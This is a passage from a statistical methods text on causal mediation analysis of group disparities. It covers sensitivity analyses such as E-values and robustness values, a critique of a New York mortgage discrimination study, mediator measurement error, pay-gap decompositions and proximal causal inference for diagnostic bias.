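*Challenges in Obtaining Valid Causal Effect Estimates with Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) warns that plain imputation or weighting with machine learning may not give a valid confidence interval, and recommends doubly robust estimators. For example, in one simulation with 500 people in *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026), the nominal 95% interval from flexible imputation models contained the true total effect only 84.2% of the time. A correction of the doubly robust kind raised this to 95.6%.

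Bootstrapping a doubly robust estimator does not always improve its confidence intervals. *Improved inference for doubly robust estimators of heterogeneous treatment effects* (2021) examined estimates of how treatment effects vary between people and found that the bootstrap improved the intervals only with linear models and few background variables. With random forests, lasso or splines, the standard errors were either still too small or unreasonably large, sometimes more than twice the correct size.

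There is often a simpler way to get the standard error. A cross-fitted doubly robust estimate is an average of one number per person, so the analyst can divide the standard deviation of those numbers by the square root of the number of people. Dividing is correct here because each number comes from a different person. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020) lists simple variance estimates like this one among the advantages of doubly robust methods. If patients are clustered in hospitals, the calculation has to allow for that too.

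Conventional models can also produce intervals that are too narrow. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) tested the weighting method with a continuous mediator whose spread was uneven. In the worst setting, the bootstrap intervals for the indirect effect contained the true value in only 79% of datasets. The standard deviation of the estimates across datasets was 0.21, while the average bootstrap standard error was 0.11.

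### What the interval leaves out

Even a correctly computed interval covers only sampling variation, which is how much the estimate would change with another draw of applicants from the same population. It does not cover bias from a wrong model, a tainted mediator, selection into the records or a hidden common cause. Every resample contains the same bias, so the spread of the replicates does not reveal it.

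*On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (2019) points out that once the bias is as large as the standard error, coverage falls below the nominal level, often far below. For a normally distributed estimate, a bias of one standard error reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%. A bias of two standard errors, which is only 4.4 points in the care programme, reduces it to 48%.

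More data can make a biased estimate more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. In the version of the programme with advocates, the true direct effect was zero, but an analyst who did not know about the advocates estimated +5. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about +1 to +9, so the analyst would report a statistically significant preference for group 1. With 10,000 per group, the interval runs from +3.8 to +6.2.

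## Testing how much hidden bias would remove the direct effect

The analyst can't tell from the records whether a hidden factor like the advocates exists, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This calculation is called a sensitivity analysis. Three common versions measure the factor's strength as a correlation, a ratio of rates or a share of variation.

### A correlation between two sets of errors

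Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, start from two linear regressions, one for the mediator and one for the outcome, each with an error term for everything it leaves out. A hidden factor that raises both recorded need and the chance of approval makes the two errors correlate. This correlation, ρ (rho), is the sensitivity parameter. The usual estimate assumes that ρ is zero. The analyst recalculates the indirect effect at other values of ρ and finds the value at which the effect is zero. If nothing confounds the attribute itself, the total effect stays the same, so any change in the indirect effect changes the direct effect by the same amount in the opposite direction.

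The data contain no information about ρ. Under the linear model, every value between −1 and 1 fits the records equally well.

Their example is an experiment in which people read a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed as a matter of either free speech or public order. The public-order version made readers less tolerant of the rally, apparently by making them care more about public order. This indirect effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, although it stops being statistically significant at −0.49. The obvious hidden factor is political ideology. Conservatives probably care more about public order and also tolerate the Klan more, which would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect more negative. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) observes that researchers often argue this way from the signs of the two associations.

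The result looks much weaker without the linear model. Imai and colleagues converted the variables to yes-or-no form and measured hidden bias by how much the mix of response types could differ between people with different mediator values. With a difference of about 2 percentage points, the indirect effect could be either positive or negative. The two scales are not directly comparable, but much of the apparent robustness seems to have come from the assumption of linearity. The correlation method also does not cover confounders that the attribute influences, such as doctor visits in the care programme.

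In the version of the programme with advocates, ρ is about 0.28 in group 1, and correcting for it removes the false direct effect of +5 points. In group 0, ρ is only 0.13. Using 0.28 there too would over-correct and turn the direct effect calculated from group 0's approval rates into a penalty of about 3 points. *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (2026) allows a separate correlation for each group, although its own illustrations set the two equal. It also warns that a correlation of zero does not rule out confounding when the errors are not normally distributed, which they never are for yes-or-no decisions.

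### The E-value

The E-value measures hidden confounding in ratios. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond the measured factors, to explain away an association. Suppose the factor is at most x times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the outcome rate by at most y. It can then change the observed ratio by a factor of at most

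B = xy / (x + y − 1)

Setting x equal to y and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For ratios below 1, the analyst first takes the inverse. In one study, infants fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower limit. VanderWeele and Ding recommend reporting both. If the interval already includes 1, its E-value is 1, because no confounding is needed to make it include 1.

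A small p-value does not imply a large E-value. For breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, the p-value was below 0.001 but the E-value was 1.8. For breastfeeding and the mother's risk of ovarian cancer, the p-value was 0.006 and the E-value was 3.4. The association with leukaemia was more certain, but a weaker hidden factor could explain it.

The E-value describes the worst case, so a factor that reaches it might still produce much less bias, particularly if it is rare. VanderWeele and Ding propose no cut-off for a good E-value. They add that it does not address measurement error or selection bias, so it does not account for a tainted mediator.

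For a direct effect, Ding and VanderWeele (2016) show in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* that the same formula applies if x is redefined to compare how common the hidden factor is in the two groups among people with the same mediator value. In the advocates example, half of each group has an advocate, so an analyst who compared all applicants would find a ratio of 1 and dismiss advocates as an explanation. But among applicants with high recorded need, everyone in group 1 has an advocate and only two thirds of group 0 do, a ratio of 1.5. Having an advocate also raises the approval rate of low-need applicants from 20% to 50%, a ratio of 2.5. The false direct effect is 58/53 = 1.09 as a ratio, with an E-value of 1.42. Both of the advocates' ratios exceed that E-value, so they are strong enough to possibly explain the effect.

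In the original care programme, the direct effect expressed as a ratio is 43/54 = 0.80, which gives an E-value of 1.82. At the interval limit closest to zero (−6.7 points), the E-value is about 1.5.

### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure strength by partial R², the share of the variation left over by the measured factors that a hidden factor would explain. The robustness value is the share it would have to explain of both the exposure and the outcome to bring a regression coefficient to zero. Readers can calculate it from a published table. They divide the coefficient's t-value by the square root of the degrees of freedom to get f, and then

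RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The worked example is a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more or less favourable to peace. Injury was associated with more favourable attitudes, with a t-value of 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, so f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A hidden factor that explained less than 13.9% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes could not reduce the estimate to zero. A factor that explained 7.6% of the remaining variation in both would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

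In the care programme with 1,000 people per group, the simple regression gave a direct effect of −10 points. Its robustness value is about 10% for removing the effect and 6% for removing its statistical significance. With ten times as many applicants, the 6% would rise to about 9%, but the 10% would not change because it depends on how much of the variation in decisions is associated with group membership, not on sample size.

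This method handles one coefficient at a time. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) extends it to direct and indirect effects in linear models. The extension requires three shares, because the hidden factor may be related to the attribute, the mediator and the decision.

### Comparing a hidden factor with measured ones

A robustness value of 10% means little unless someone judges whether an unmeasured factor that strong could exist. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that this usually requires judging plausibility directly or comparing the factor with those in the data.

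Cinelli and Hazlett use gender as the benchmark in Darfur. Attackers could see a person's gender and targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. A hidden factor as strong as gender would explain at most 1% of the remaining variation in injury and 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes, and would leave 77% of the estimated effect. A factor three times as strong would leave 32%, which might no longer be statistically significant.

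In the care programme, suppose age is the strongest measured influence, and a hidden factor three times as strong would explain 6% of the remaining variation in group membership and 9% of that in decisions. The bias is then

SE × √(df × 0.06 × 0.09 / (1 − 0.06))

where SE is the standard error of the coefficient and df the degrees of freedom. With a standard error of 2.1 points, this comes to about 7 points, so 3 of the 10 would remain.

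Leaving a hidden factor out of a regression also distorts the apparent strength of the measured factors. Cinelli and Hazlett show that the common shortcut of comparing the hidden factor with these fitted strengths can therefore mislead, and they give formal bounds that correct for the distortion. For E-values, VanderWeele and Ding suggest leaving out each measured factor in turn and calculating the corresponding figure for it.

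Such comparisons are not proof, and *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that the bias from observed factors may not indicate anything about the bias from unobserved ones. The comparison is most convincing when the analyst can argue, as in Darfur, that the data include the most important influence.

### Extensions to gaps between groups

Many studies of group gaps ask how much a gap would shrink if both groups had the same distribution of some mediator, which avoids defining an effect of race. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis*, provide two sensitivity methods for this question, one based on regression coefficients and the other on R². Both also work for interventional indirect effects. *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Heath Disparity Research* (2020) applied the coefficient method to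 the gap in cardiovascular health between Black women and White men. A hidden factor could have overturned the results only if it differed between the groups by more than any of the measured factors used for comparison.

Shen, Visoki and colleagues (2024), in *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, estimated that more parental support would slightly reduce the excess of suicidal thoughts among sexual minority youth, but the estimate was sensitive to hidden confounding. Their analysis limited how far a hidden factor could shift each person's odds of having that support and used a percentile bootstrap for the intervals. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) sets the strength of its hypothetical hidden factor by treating a measured variable, educational expectations, as if it were unmeasured.

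Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, derive a bound in percentage points, which suits allocation decisions better than ratios do. At a given mediator level, hidden confounding can distort a group's average outcome by at most

√(v × (γ − 1))

Here v is the variance in the outcome due to the hidden factor, and γ is the largest ratio between the frequency of any value of that factor at this mediator level and its frequency in the whole group. Advocates are twice as common among group 1's high-need applicants as in the whole group, so γ is 2. Having an advocate raises the approval rate by 30 percentage points, and half of the group has one, so v is 0.3² × 0.25 = 0.0225. The bound is 15 points. The true distortion is also 15 points, because staff approve 80% of these applicants but would approve 65% of group 1 if everyone in it had high recorded need. Ohnishi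 and Li assume that the attribute is randomised, so a study of race would have to deal with confounding of race separately.

### A mortgage study from New York

Rajamanickam reports an E-value for a direct effect of race on lending. The data are 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, of which 6,744 came from Black applicants. Lenders refused 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the White ones. The mediators are the ratio of debt payments to income, the ratio of the loan to the property's value, income and credit score. A doubly robust, cross-fitted estimator, run on a subsample of 30,000 and adjusted for neighbourhood income and minority share, gave these interventional effects:

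| | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 7.9 | not reported |
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

The study concludes that about 77% of the disparity runs through finances and that the other 23% is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

The study reports an E-value of 1.68 for the direct effect, calculated by adding 1.86 percentage points to the White refusal rate of 9.5%. This falls short of the study's own standard for robustness, which is a value well above 2.0. The results do not include an E-value for the lower limit of the effect. That limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points on 9.5%, a ratio of 1.0105, which gives an E-value of about 1.11.

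Very little hidden bias would therefore make the direct effect statistically insignificant. Suppose that among applicants with the same recorded finances, 40% of Black applicants and 30% of White applicants have low cash reserves, and that low reserves raise the chance of refusal by 1 percentage point. The difference in reserves then adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points to the gap, which is enough to bring the lower limit of the confidence interval to zero. To remove the whole direct effect of 1.9 points, low reserves would have to raise the chance of refusal by 19 points. The arithmetic is the same whether cash reserves are a confounder or an unrecorded mediator.

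The E-value also depends on which outcome is counted. If the study had counted approvals, the same 1.86 points would be a ratio of 90.5/88.6 = 1.02, with an E-value of only 1.17. The study also describes the hidden factor's link to race without holding the mediators constant, so a reader who followed that description would dismiss a factor such as the advocates.

### Where the proof fails

The advocates example contradicted the study's claim that it can estimate interventional effects despite hidden confounding of the mediators and the decision. The error lies early in the proof, where W stands for the measured background characteristics:

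E[Y(a, m) | W] = E[Y(a, m) | A=a, W] = E[Y | A=a, M=m, W]

The first step holds if nothing hidden confounds race and the decision. The second step replaces everyone in group a with only those members whose mediator value is actually m. The proof justifies this by consistency and overlap, but consistency applies only to people who already have that value. Extending their outcomes to the rest of the group requires that no hidden factor affect both the mediator and the decision. The study set out to avoid that assumption. In the advocates example, the second step equates 65% with 80%.

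Ding and VanderWeele kept that assumption for the random-draw version of the effects. Adding it here would repair the proof, but the result would be a standard estimate with the usual weakness.

The claim that the interventional direct effect is a lower bound on the natural direct effect fails for a different reason. The study infers it from monotonicity, the assumption that worse finances never reduce anyone's chance of refusal. But given W, a person's own M(0) and the random draw have the same distribution, so the two effects differ only if people with high values of M(0) respond more or less strongly to the mediator than others do. Monotonicity does not determine which. The proof also cites Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex or concave function, and a monotone function need not be either.

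The care programme with persistent applicants is a counterexample. More recorded need never lowers anyone's chance of approval there, so monotonicity holds. The interventional direct effect was −11 points and the natural one was −16. Suppose instead that the staff's attitude were reversed, so that among group 1's high-need applicants they approved 80% of the persistent ones and 30% of the others. The table of approval rates and the interventional effect would stay the same, but the natural effect would be −6. An analyst who reported 11 points as a lower bound would then be reporting nearly twice the true figure.

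### Credit scores inferred from the decision

The public records contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam imputed them from the interest rate on approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refusing other applications. The lender records that reason after deciding, so the supposed mediator is partly a consequence of the decision.

In an extreme case, this could hide discrimination completely. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of White applicants and 20% of equally creditworthy Black applicants, and writes "credit history" on every refusal. If the imputation gives a low score to everyone refused and a high score to everyone approved, the score predicts the decision perfectly in both groups. The estimated direct effect is then zero and the estimated indirect effect is 10 percentage points, although race was the only reason for the gap. The study treats the problem as classical measurement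 error, which would probably make the indirect effect look too small. But classical error is unrelated to the decision, and this error comes from the decision itself, so the estimated indirect effect could just as well be too large.

These results support only a descriptive conclusion. Black applicants in New York were refused more often, and most of the gap is associated with recorded and imputed differences in finances. Among applicants who look alike on those measures, a gap of about 2 points remains, with an interval that barely excludes zero. This is close to the 2-point gap found in the confidential national data with real credit scores, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the years, places and methods differ. An analysis without the imputed scores would be easier to interpret, though it would leave more of the gap unexplained.

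The study's figures also provide a rough benchmark. It attributes 2.4 points of the gap to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to the imputed credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the loan-to-value ratio. These figures are approximate because the study divided the indirect effect in proportion to regression coefficients. Even so, an unrecorded financial factor that mattered as much as the debt-to-income ratio would be enough to account for the whole direct effect of 1.9 points.

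## Why an unexplained difference is not yet discrimination

The direct effect is a remainder because it includes every route that the analyst has not measured. *Mediation Analysis to Investigate Differences in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Stage* (Rizvi, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) examines why Black men in Louisiana are diagnosed with prostate cancer at a later stage than White men, and explicitly defines the direct effect as the racial disparity that the variables in the model cannot explain.

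### What can fill the remainder

Suppose an analyst of the care programme uses recorded need as the only mediator and finds a direct effect of −5 percentage points. Any of these hospitals could have produced it:

- Staff approve 5 points fewer applicants from group 1 at every level of need.
- Staff give lower priority to people who already have a home nurse and approve them 25 points less often. At every level of need, 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have a home nurse, but the analyst's data don't include this.
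- Staff judge each applicant's need correctly and treat both groups alike, but the analyst's record of need contains errors.
- Need has three levels. In both groups, staff approve 30% of applicants at the low and middle levels and 55% at the high level. The analyst's model assumes that approval rises by the same amount with each level.
- Staff treat all applicants alike, but in group 0 many people with weak cases never apply.
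- Half of the files in each group contain no assessment of need. Staff know that group 1's applicants have less need on average, so they approve 40% of its incomplete files and 50% of group 0's.

The three-level hospital example shows how the wrong model form creates an unexplained remainder. Suppose 40% of group 0 have low need, 20% middle and 40% high, while the shares in group 1 are 20%, 60% and 20%. The average level is the same in both groups, so a straight-line model attributes none of the gap to need. But the approval rates are 40% and 35%, because group 1 has fewer people at the one level that affects approval. An interaction term would not help, since a separate line for each group still passes through that group's averages. Entering the three levels as categories gives the correct remainder of zero. Park and colleagues warn about a related assumption, that a mediator has the same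 effect for everyone. They cite evidence that minorities gain less from education because of discrimination.

Suppose that, at the hospital where some people never apply, half of each group have a strong supporting letter, whatever their need. In both groups, staff approve 60% of applicants with such a letter and 30% of those without. A charity helps everyone in group 1 to apply, but in group 0 half of the people without a strong letter don't apply. Two thirds of group 0's applicants then have a strong letter, so staff approve 50% of them and only 45% of group 1's. If everyone had applied, leaving the letters out of the data would not have biased the comparison between the groups.

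Only two of the six hospitals decide differently because of group membership itself. One approves fewer people from group 1 at every level, and the other guesses from group averages, which economists call statistical discrimination. The staff who guess may bear no ill will, and their guess about the average may be accurate, but a very ill applicant from group 1 with an incomplete file still has a 10-point lower chance of approval than an equally ill one from group 0. Assessing every applicant would remove this difference, but not the one at the hospital that penalises group 1 at every level.

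### A record that is right 80% of the time

Errors in the record can leave an unexplained difference between groups even when, unlike the errors in a tainted mediator, they are equally common in both. Suppose staff decide only on true need, approving 70% of applicants with high need and 30% of the others. Need is high for 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The staff examine the applicants themselves, but the analyst has only a record of need that is correct for 80% of applicants in each group.

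| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High true need | 60% | 40% |
| High recorded need | 56% | 44% |
| Approval rate at high recorded need | 64.3% | 59.1% |
| Approval rate at low recorded need | 40.9% | 35.7% |
| Approval rate overall | 54% | 46% |

The true direct effect is zero, and need mediates the whole gap of −8 points. But the analyst finds a difference of 5.2 points at both levels of recorded need, and so reports a direct effect of −5.2 points, or 65% of the total effect.

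This happens because a high record is more often correct in the group where high need is more common. Of every 100 people in group 0, 48 have high need and a record that shows it, and another 8 have a high record by mistake, so 86% of the high records are correct. In group 1 the numbers are 32 and 12, so only 73% are correct. Applicants with the same high record in the analyst's data therefore differ by group in how likely they are to have high need.

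With 5,000 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to −3. With 50,000, it narrows around the same wrong value, to between −5.8 and −4.6, as it did in the example with the advocates. Better measurement shrinks the false direct effect, but slowly. The effect is still −3.0 points when the record is right 90% of the time, and −1.6 points, a fifth of the gap, when it is right 95% of the time.

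The direction of this error is predictable. *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) reviews earlier work showing that equal error rates in a yes-or-no mediator make the natural direct effect look too large and the indirect effect too small. Similarly, *On the Nondifferential Misclassification* (Ogburn and VanderWeele) proves that adjusting for a mismeasured yes-or-no confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted and true values, unless the effect under study reverses direction between levels of the confounder. In the example, −5.2 likewise lies between −8 and 0.

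Coarse categories distort the estimate in a similar way, even when every entry is correct. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) simulates 10,000 people with a true direct effect of 1.0 and a total effect of 17.0. When the simulation replaces the mediator with a label for above or below the median, the estimated direct effect is 15.6, so about nine tenths of the indirect effect is counted as direct. An analyst who has only "high" and "low" in place of a detailed assessment should expect some of the same bias.

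### Correcting for the errors

If the analyst knows how often the record is right, here 80% of the time for both high and low need, they can calculate the approval rate among people with truly high need. Let p be the true share of group 0 with high need. The record shows high need for 56% of the group, so 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.56, which gives p = 60%. The same correction works for approved applicants. In group 0, 54% of people have a place, and 36% have both a place and a record of high need. The share with both a place and truly high need is therefore (0.36 − 0.2 × 0.54) / 0.6 = 42%. Dividing 42% by 60% gives an approval rate of 70% among people with truly high need, and the same calculation for group 1 also gives 70%.

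The result depends heavily on the assumed accuracy:

| Assumed accuracy of the record | Corrected direct effect |
|---|---|
| 100% | −5.2 points |
| 90% | −3.6 points |
| 80% (the truth) | 0 |
| 75% | +3.7 points |

An analyst who assumed 75% would report that staff favour group 1. The algebra also requires that the errors be unrelated to the decision, so it gives the wrong answer if clerks correct the files of approved applicants more carefully.

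Hochstedler Webb and Wells offer three methods for when the record's accuracy is unknown. They estimate it from a variable that affects how often the record is wrong, which in a hospital might be the length of the consultation. Their methods assume that the record is better than chance, because otherwise the model could swap high and low need. For a continuous mediator in a linear model, *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) describes a shorter correction, which divides the estimated indirect effect by the share of the measured variation that is real and subtracts the result from the total effect to get the direct effect. If the total effect is −10 points, the estimated indirect effect is −3 and 60% of the variation within each group is real, the indirect effect becomes −5 and the direct effect shrinks from −7 to −5.

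Few analysts seem to take these steps. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, notes that the literature has discussed measurement error far less than confounding. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological papers, describes an exception. Jackson and colleagues examined how far medical events explained a difference in deaths between users of different antipsychotic drugs. They recalculated the result assuming that the records had captured 75% of the events, then lower percentages down to 25%. For some kinds of event, the mediated share rose as the assumed percentage fell.

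Missing data in only one group can also make two groups appear to differ. In *Disparate Effect Of Missing Mediators On Transportability of Causal Effects* (2024), the indirect effect is the same for advantaged and disadvantaged people when the mediator data are complete. When only the disadvantaged group's data have gaps and the assumed bias from those gaps is large, that group's estimate falls from about 2.7 to 0.3, with an interval from −5.2 to 6.5. The advantaged group's estimate stays near 2.8. A reader could easily mistake this for a real difference in the indirect effect.

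### When a remainder of zero hides unequal treatment

All of these errors can also hide discrimination. Suppose staff penalise group 1 by 5 points at every level of need but give priority to people who live alone, approving them 25 points more often. If 35% of group 1 and 15% of group 0 live alone, and the data don't record who does, group 1's resulting 5-point advantage exactly cancels the penalty.

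A noisy record can also hide discrimination. If group 1 has more need, 60% against 40%, the record that is right 80% of the time produces a false direct effect of +5.2 points. This offsets the 5-point penalty, so the analyst finds an effect of only +0.2 points. Penalties and preferences in different subgroups can also cancel, as at the startup that favoured young men and older women.

Sometimes the unequal treatment is in the mediator. Ireland's Central Statistics Office analysed the pay of its own staff and found that grade accounted for 72.9% of the variation and gender for 0.1%. It concluded that there was no strong evidence of a gender pay gap after adjustment. That conclusion is about people in the same grade. If managers promoted women more slowly, the resulting pay difference would be counted under grade. Reporting a share of variation also makes differences look small. With equal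 numbers of women and men spread evenly over the grades, 0.1% of the variation is a pay difference of about 6% of a standard deviation, or €1,000 a year if the standard deviation were €16,000.

Rizvi and colleagues go further than the CSO, writing that the intermediate variables completely explain the relationship between race and stage at diagnosis. Their estimate of the direct effect of race was −0.022, but its interval, from −0.095 to 0.071, is too wide to establish that. They also chose their 12 variables from 168 candidates partly for being associated with both race and stage. Such variables are the most likely to account for the gap statistically, whether or not they cause anything. One of the 12 is an index of cancer risk from polluted air, to which they attribute 7.2% of the disparity. Yet in their data, Black men had higher values on this index and late diagnosis became less likely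 as it rose, which on its face should have narrowed the gap.

### How researchers word the remainder

European statistical offices publish a remainder of this kind for the pay gap between women and men. Pay is not an allocation decision in the sense used here, but the gap can be divided in the same way. Statistikamt Nord, the statistical office for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, reports in *Verdienste in Hamburg 2025* (2026) that women in Hamburg earned 17% less per hour than men. Differences in occupation, industry, level of responsibility and part-time work accounted for 10 percentage points, leaving 7 unexplained. The office calls these 7 points a kind of upper limit for pay discrimination, and adds that the figure would have been smaller with data on salary negotiations and career breaks. Germany's federal office describes the national remainder of about 6% in the same way, according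 to The Star's *Women are being paid less than men in Germany* (2026).

Calling the unexplained 7 points an upper limit on discrimination is much better than saying "women lose 7% to discrimination", but it is still too strong. It holds only if the missing factors, taken together, favour men and the measured factors are themselves free of discrimination. If an employer keeps women out of senior posts, the calculation counts the resulting gap among the 10 explained points, so total discrimination could exceed 7 points.

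The Swiss government (Conseil fédéral, 2025) reported that 48.2% of the 2022 gender pay gap was unexplained. Among employees with otherwise identical profiles, the unexplained difference was 8.8% for married people and 2.8% for single people. Marriage and parenthood therefore help to account for the gap, but the government held that nobody may use them to legitimise it. The unexplained difference had shrunk to 6.5% by 2024, when the overall gap was 15.7%, according to Le News' *Switzerland's gender pay gap shrinks to its lowest ever* (2026). We can't tell from these figures alone whether employers changed their behaviour or male and female employees became more alike in ways that nobody recorded.

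Decompositions also differ in what they count as "explained". Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, splits the pay gap into a part explained by different characteristics, a part explained by different returns to the same characteristics, and an unexplained residual. An employer who paid women less than men for the same degree would contribute to the second part, which the traditional wage decomposition counts as unexplained.

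Some health researchers are less cautious. In *Decomposing interaction and mediating effects of race/ethnicity and circulating blood levels*, Higgins Tejera, Ware and colleagues (2023) examined why dementia is more common among older Black Americans than older White Americans. The outcome is a disease, not an allocation, but the reasoning is common in studies of both. The only mediator was a high blood level of the protein cystatin C, which indicates poor kidney function. Mediation through cystatin C accounted for 2% of the disparity, and the direct effect of race accounted for 91% (interval 78% to 105%). The researchers attribute this direct effect to other pathways through which racism operates.

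That may well be true, given the lifelong effects of segregated schools and poor housing. But the 91% isn't evidence for it, because the analysis measured none of those pathways. Average cystatin C was 1.18 mg/L in Black participants and 1.11 in White participants, so cystatin C could hardly have explained much of the disparity. Using random numbers as the mediator would have left about 100% unexplained. The study also uses race as a proxy for exposure to racism, so any effect of race counts as an effect of racism by definition.

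Some of the disparity may come from the standard dementia classification, which may detect dementia better in some racial groups than in others. Higgins Tejera and colleagues therefore tried another classification designed to be equally sensitive across groups. Black participants with high cystatin C had 7.0 times the dementia prevalence of White participants with low levels under the standard classification, but 2.6 times under the alternative. The 91% comes from the standard classification. Survival could also distort the results. Earlier research found high cystatin C more often in Black than in White adults in their fifties but less often from the age of 60, perhaps because some of those with high levels had died.

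*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), a paper on auditing algorithms, states that the direct effect of an attribute on a decision is always discriminatory and can never be justified. This rule is defensible when the causal diagram includes every mediator. In an analysis of real records, however, the estimated direct effect also includes the effects of unrecorded mediators, such as home nurses, and of recording errors, so treating all of it as discrimination goes too far.

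### Is the remainder still the best signal available?

Someone who suspects discrimination can make a strong objection: if proof required complete measurement, nobody could ever prove discrimination from records, because no data set measures everything and an institution can always name one more factor that the analyst left out. That standard would also reward institutions for keeping poor records, since they decide what goes into the files. Governments evidently want to use these calculations. The OECD's *Measuring and Monitoring Gender Pay Gaps in Public Administrations* (2026) recommends that they use decompositions or similar methods to understand the causes of pay gaps and enable corrective action.

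The reply is right about when to investigate, but it does not make the remainder a measure of discrimination. In the example with the faulty record, −5.2 points is a good reason to re-examine some applicants. If doctors re-examined 400 of them and found that 80% of the records were right, the margin of error would put the true share between about 76% and 84%, and the corrected direct effect between about +3 and −2 points. The hospital would then have a good explanation for the difference. If the doctors found that 98% were right, a direct effect of about −5 points would remain, and the hospital would need another explanation.

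It seems fair to expect the institution to do some of this work, because it has the files and knows how its staff decide. An objection should name a factor and give some reason to think that it differs between the groups and affects decisions strongly enough to explain the gap, since any study may have missed something. The strength of an unexplained gap as evidence also depends on what the analyst has already measured. The 2-point mortgage gap that remained after adjusting for real credit scores is smaller than the 8-point gap without them, but each point of it is better evidence of unequal treatment.

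### Using several imperfect measures at once

Analysts use proximal mediation to try to recover the effect of a poorly measured mediator by combining several imperfect measures of it. In the care programme, for example, the analyst might obtain a second record of need that is also right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

1. Within group 0, compare applicants whose second record is high with those whose second record is low. Their approval rates differ by 23.4 points.
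2. Make the same comparison for the first record. It is high for 71.4% of the people with a high second record and 36.4% of the others, a difference of 35.1 points before rounding.
3. Divide 23.4 by 35.1. A 1-point difference in the first record goes with a 0.67-point difference in approvals, once the calculation allows for the record's errors. Group 1 gives the same figure.
4. The groups differ by 12 points on the first record (56% against 44%), and 12 × 0.67 = 8 points. That is the whole gap, so the direct effect is zero.

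Ordinary adjustment for the first record attributes only 0.23 points of approval to each point on that record, so it leaves 5.2 points unexplained. The two-record method works because only true need makes the records agree. If a clerk had copied the second record from the first, the two would agree perfectly, the division in the third step would give 0.23, and the false direct effect would return.

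Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis, in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, apply a more general version to medical diagnoses. The hidden mediator is a patient's true state of health. They use two sets of proxies for it:

- Answers to survey questions about pain, mood and sleep, which the patient's race or sex may influence directly but which must not influence the doctor's diagnosis.
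- Laboratory results and blood pressure, which may influence the diagnosis but which race or sex must affect only through true health.

The method estimates a controlled direct effect, averaged over the states of health in the data. It assumes that the relationships are linear in health and the attribute, that the second set has at least as many independent measures as health has relevant dimensions, and that the survey answers contain enough information about health. It also requires the usual assumptions about hidden confounding. Some of the new assumptions have testable consequences, and Liu and colleagues provide five checks.

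They first tried it on partly simulated data with a known direct effect of 0.5. Their method gave 0.54, while an ordinary regression on all the proxies gave 1.10. With a more realistic mixture of continuous and yes-or-no variables, the figures were 0.53 and 1.39. The reported margins around 0.54 and 0.53 were too narrow to include the true value, but the method's errors were much smaller than the regression's. However, the simulation used linear equations, which suit the method.

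Liu and colleagues then examined 102 combinations of a patient characteristic and a diagnosis in the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers. With all the proxies included, the data failed the checks. They therefore used an algorithm to search for subsets of proxies that passed, and found them for 34 combinations. They recommend using separate data for the search and the final estimate, but used the same data for both because they meant only to demonstrate the method. A pass after such a search is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

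Some of the results are hard to believe. The estimated effect of being female on a diagnosis of heart disease is −0.19, which the definition implies is a difference in probability. If so, about 21% of people in the database would have the diagnosis if doctors treated everyone as a man, and about 2% if they treated everyone as a woman. The actual figure is 10.7%. Removing a few influential patients also made the estimated effects considerably smaller.

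For Black patients and chronic kidney disease, the estimate was +0.14, meaning that doctors diagnosed the disease too readily. Yet many doctors at the time used a race-adjusted formula that is now known to have missed kidney disease in Black patients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and advise checking the proxies and the hospital's procedures in such cases. This combination of group and disease only just passed one of the checks, scoring 23.3 against a threshold of 23.1. The laboratory results also came from the day people joined the database, so doctors may never have seen them.

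Liu and colleagues call the direct effect "implicit bias", meaning doctors' unconscious bias, but they too define it as what remains after removing the effect through health. That remainder would also include the effects of conscious prejudice, of differences in how readily patients report symptoms to their doctors, and of a formula that adjusts for race.

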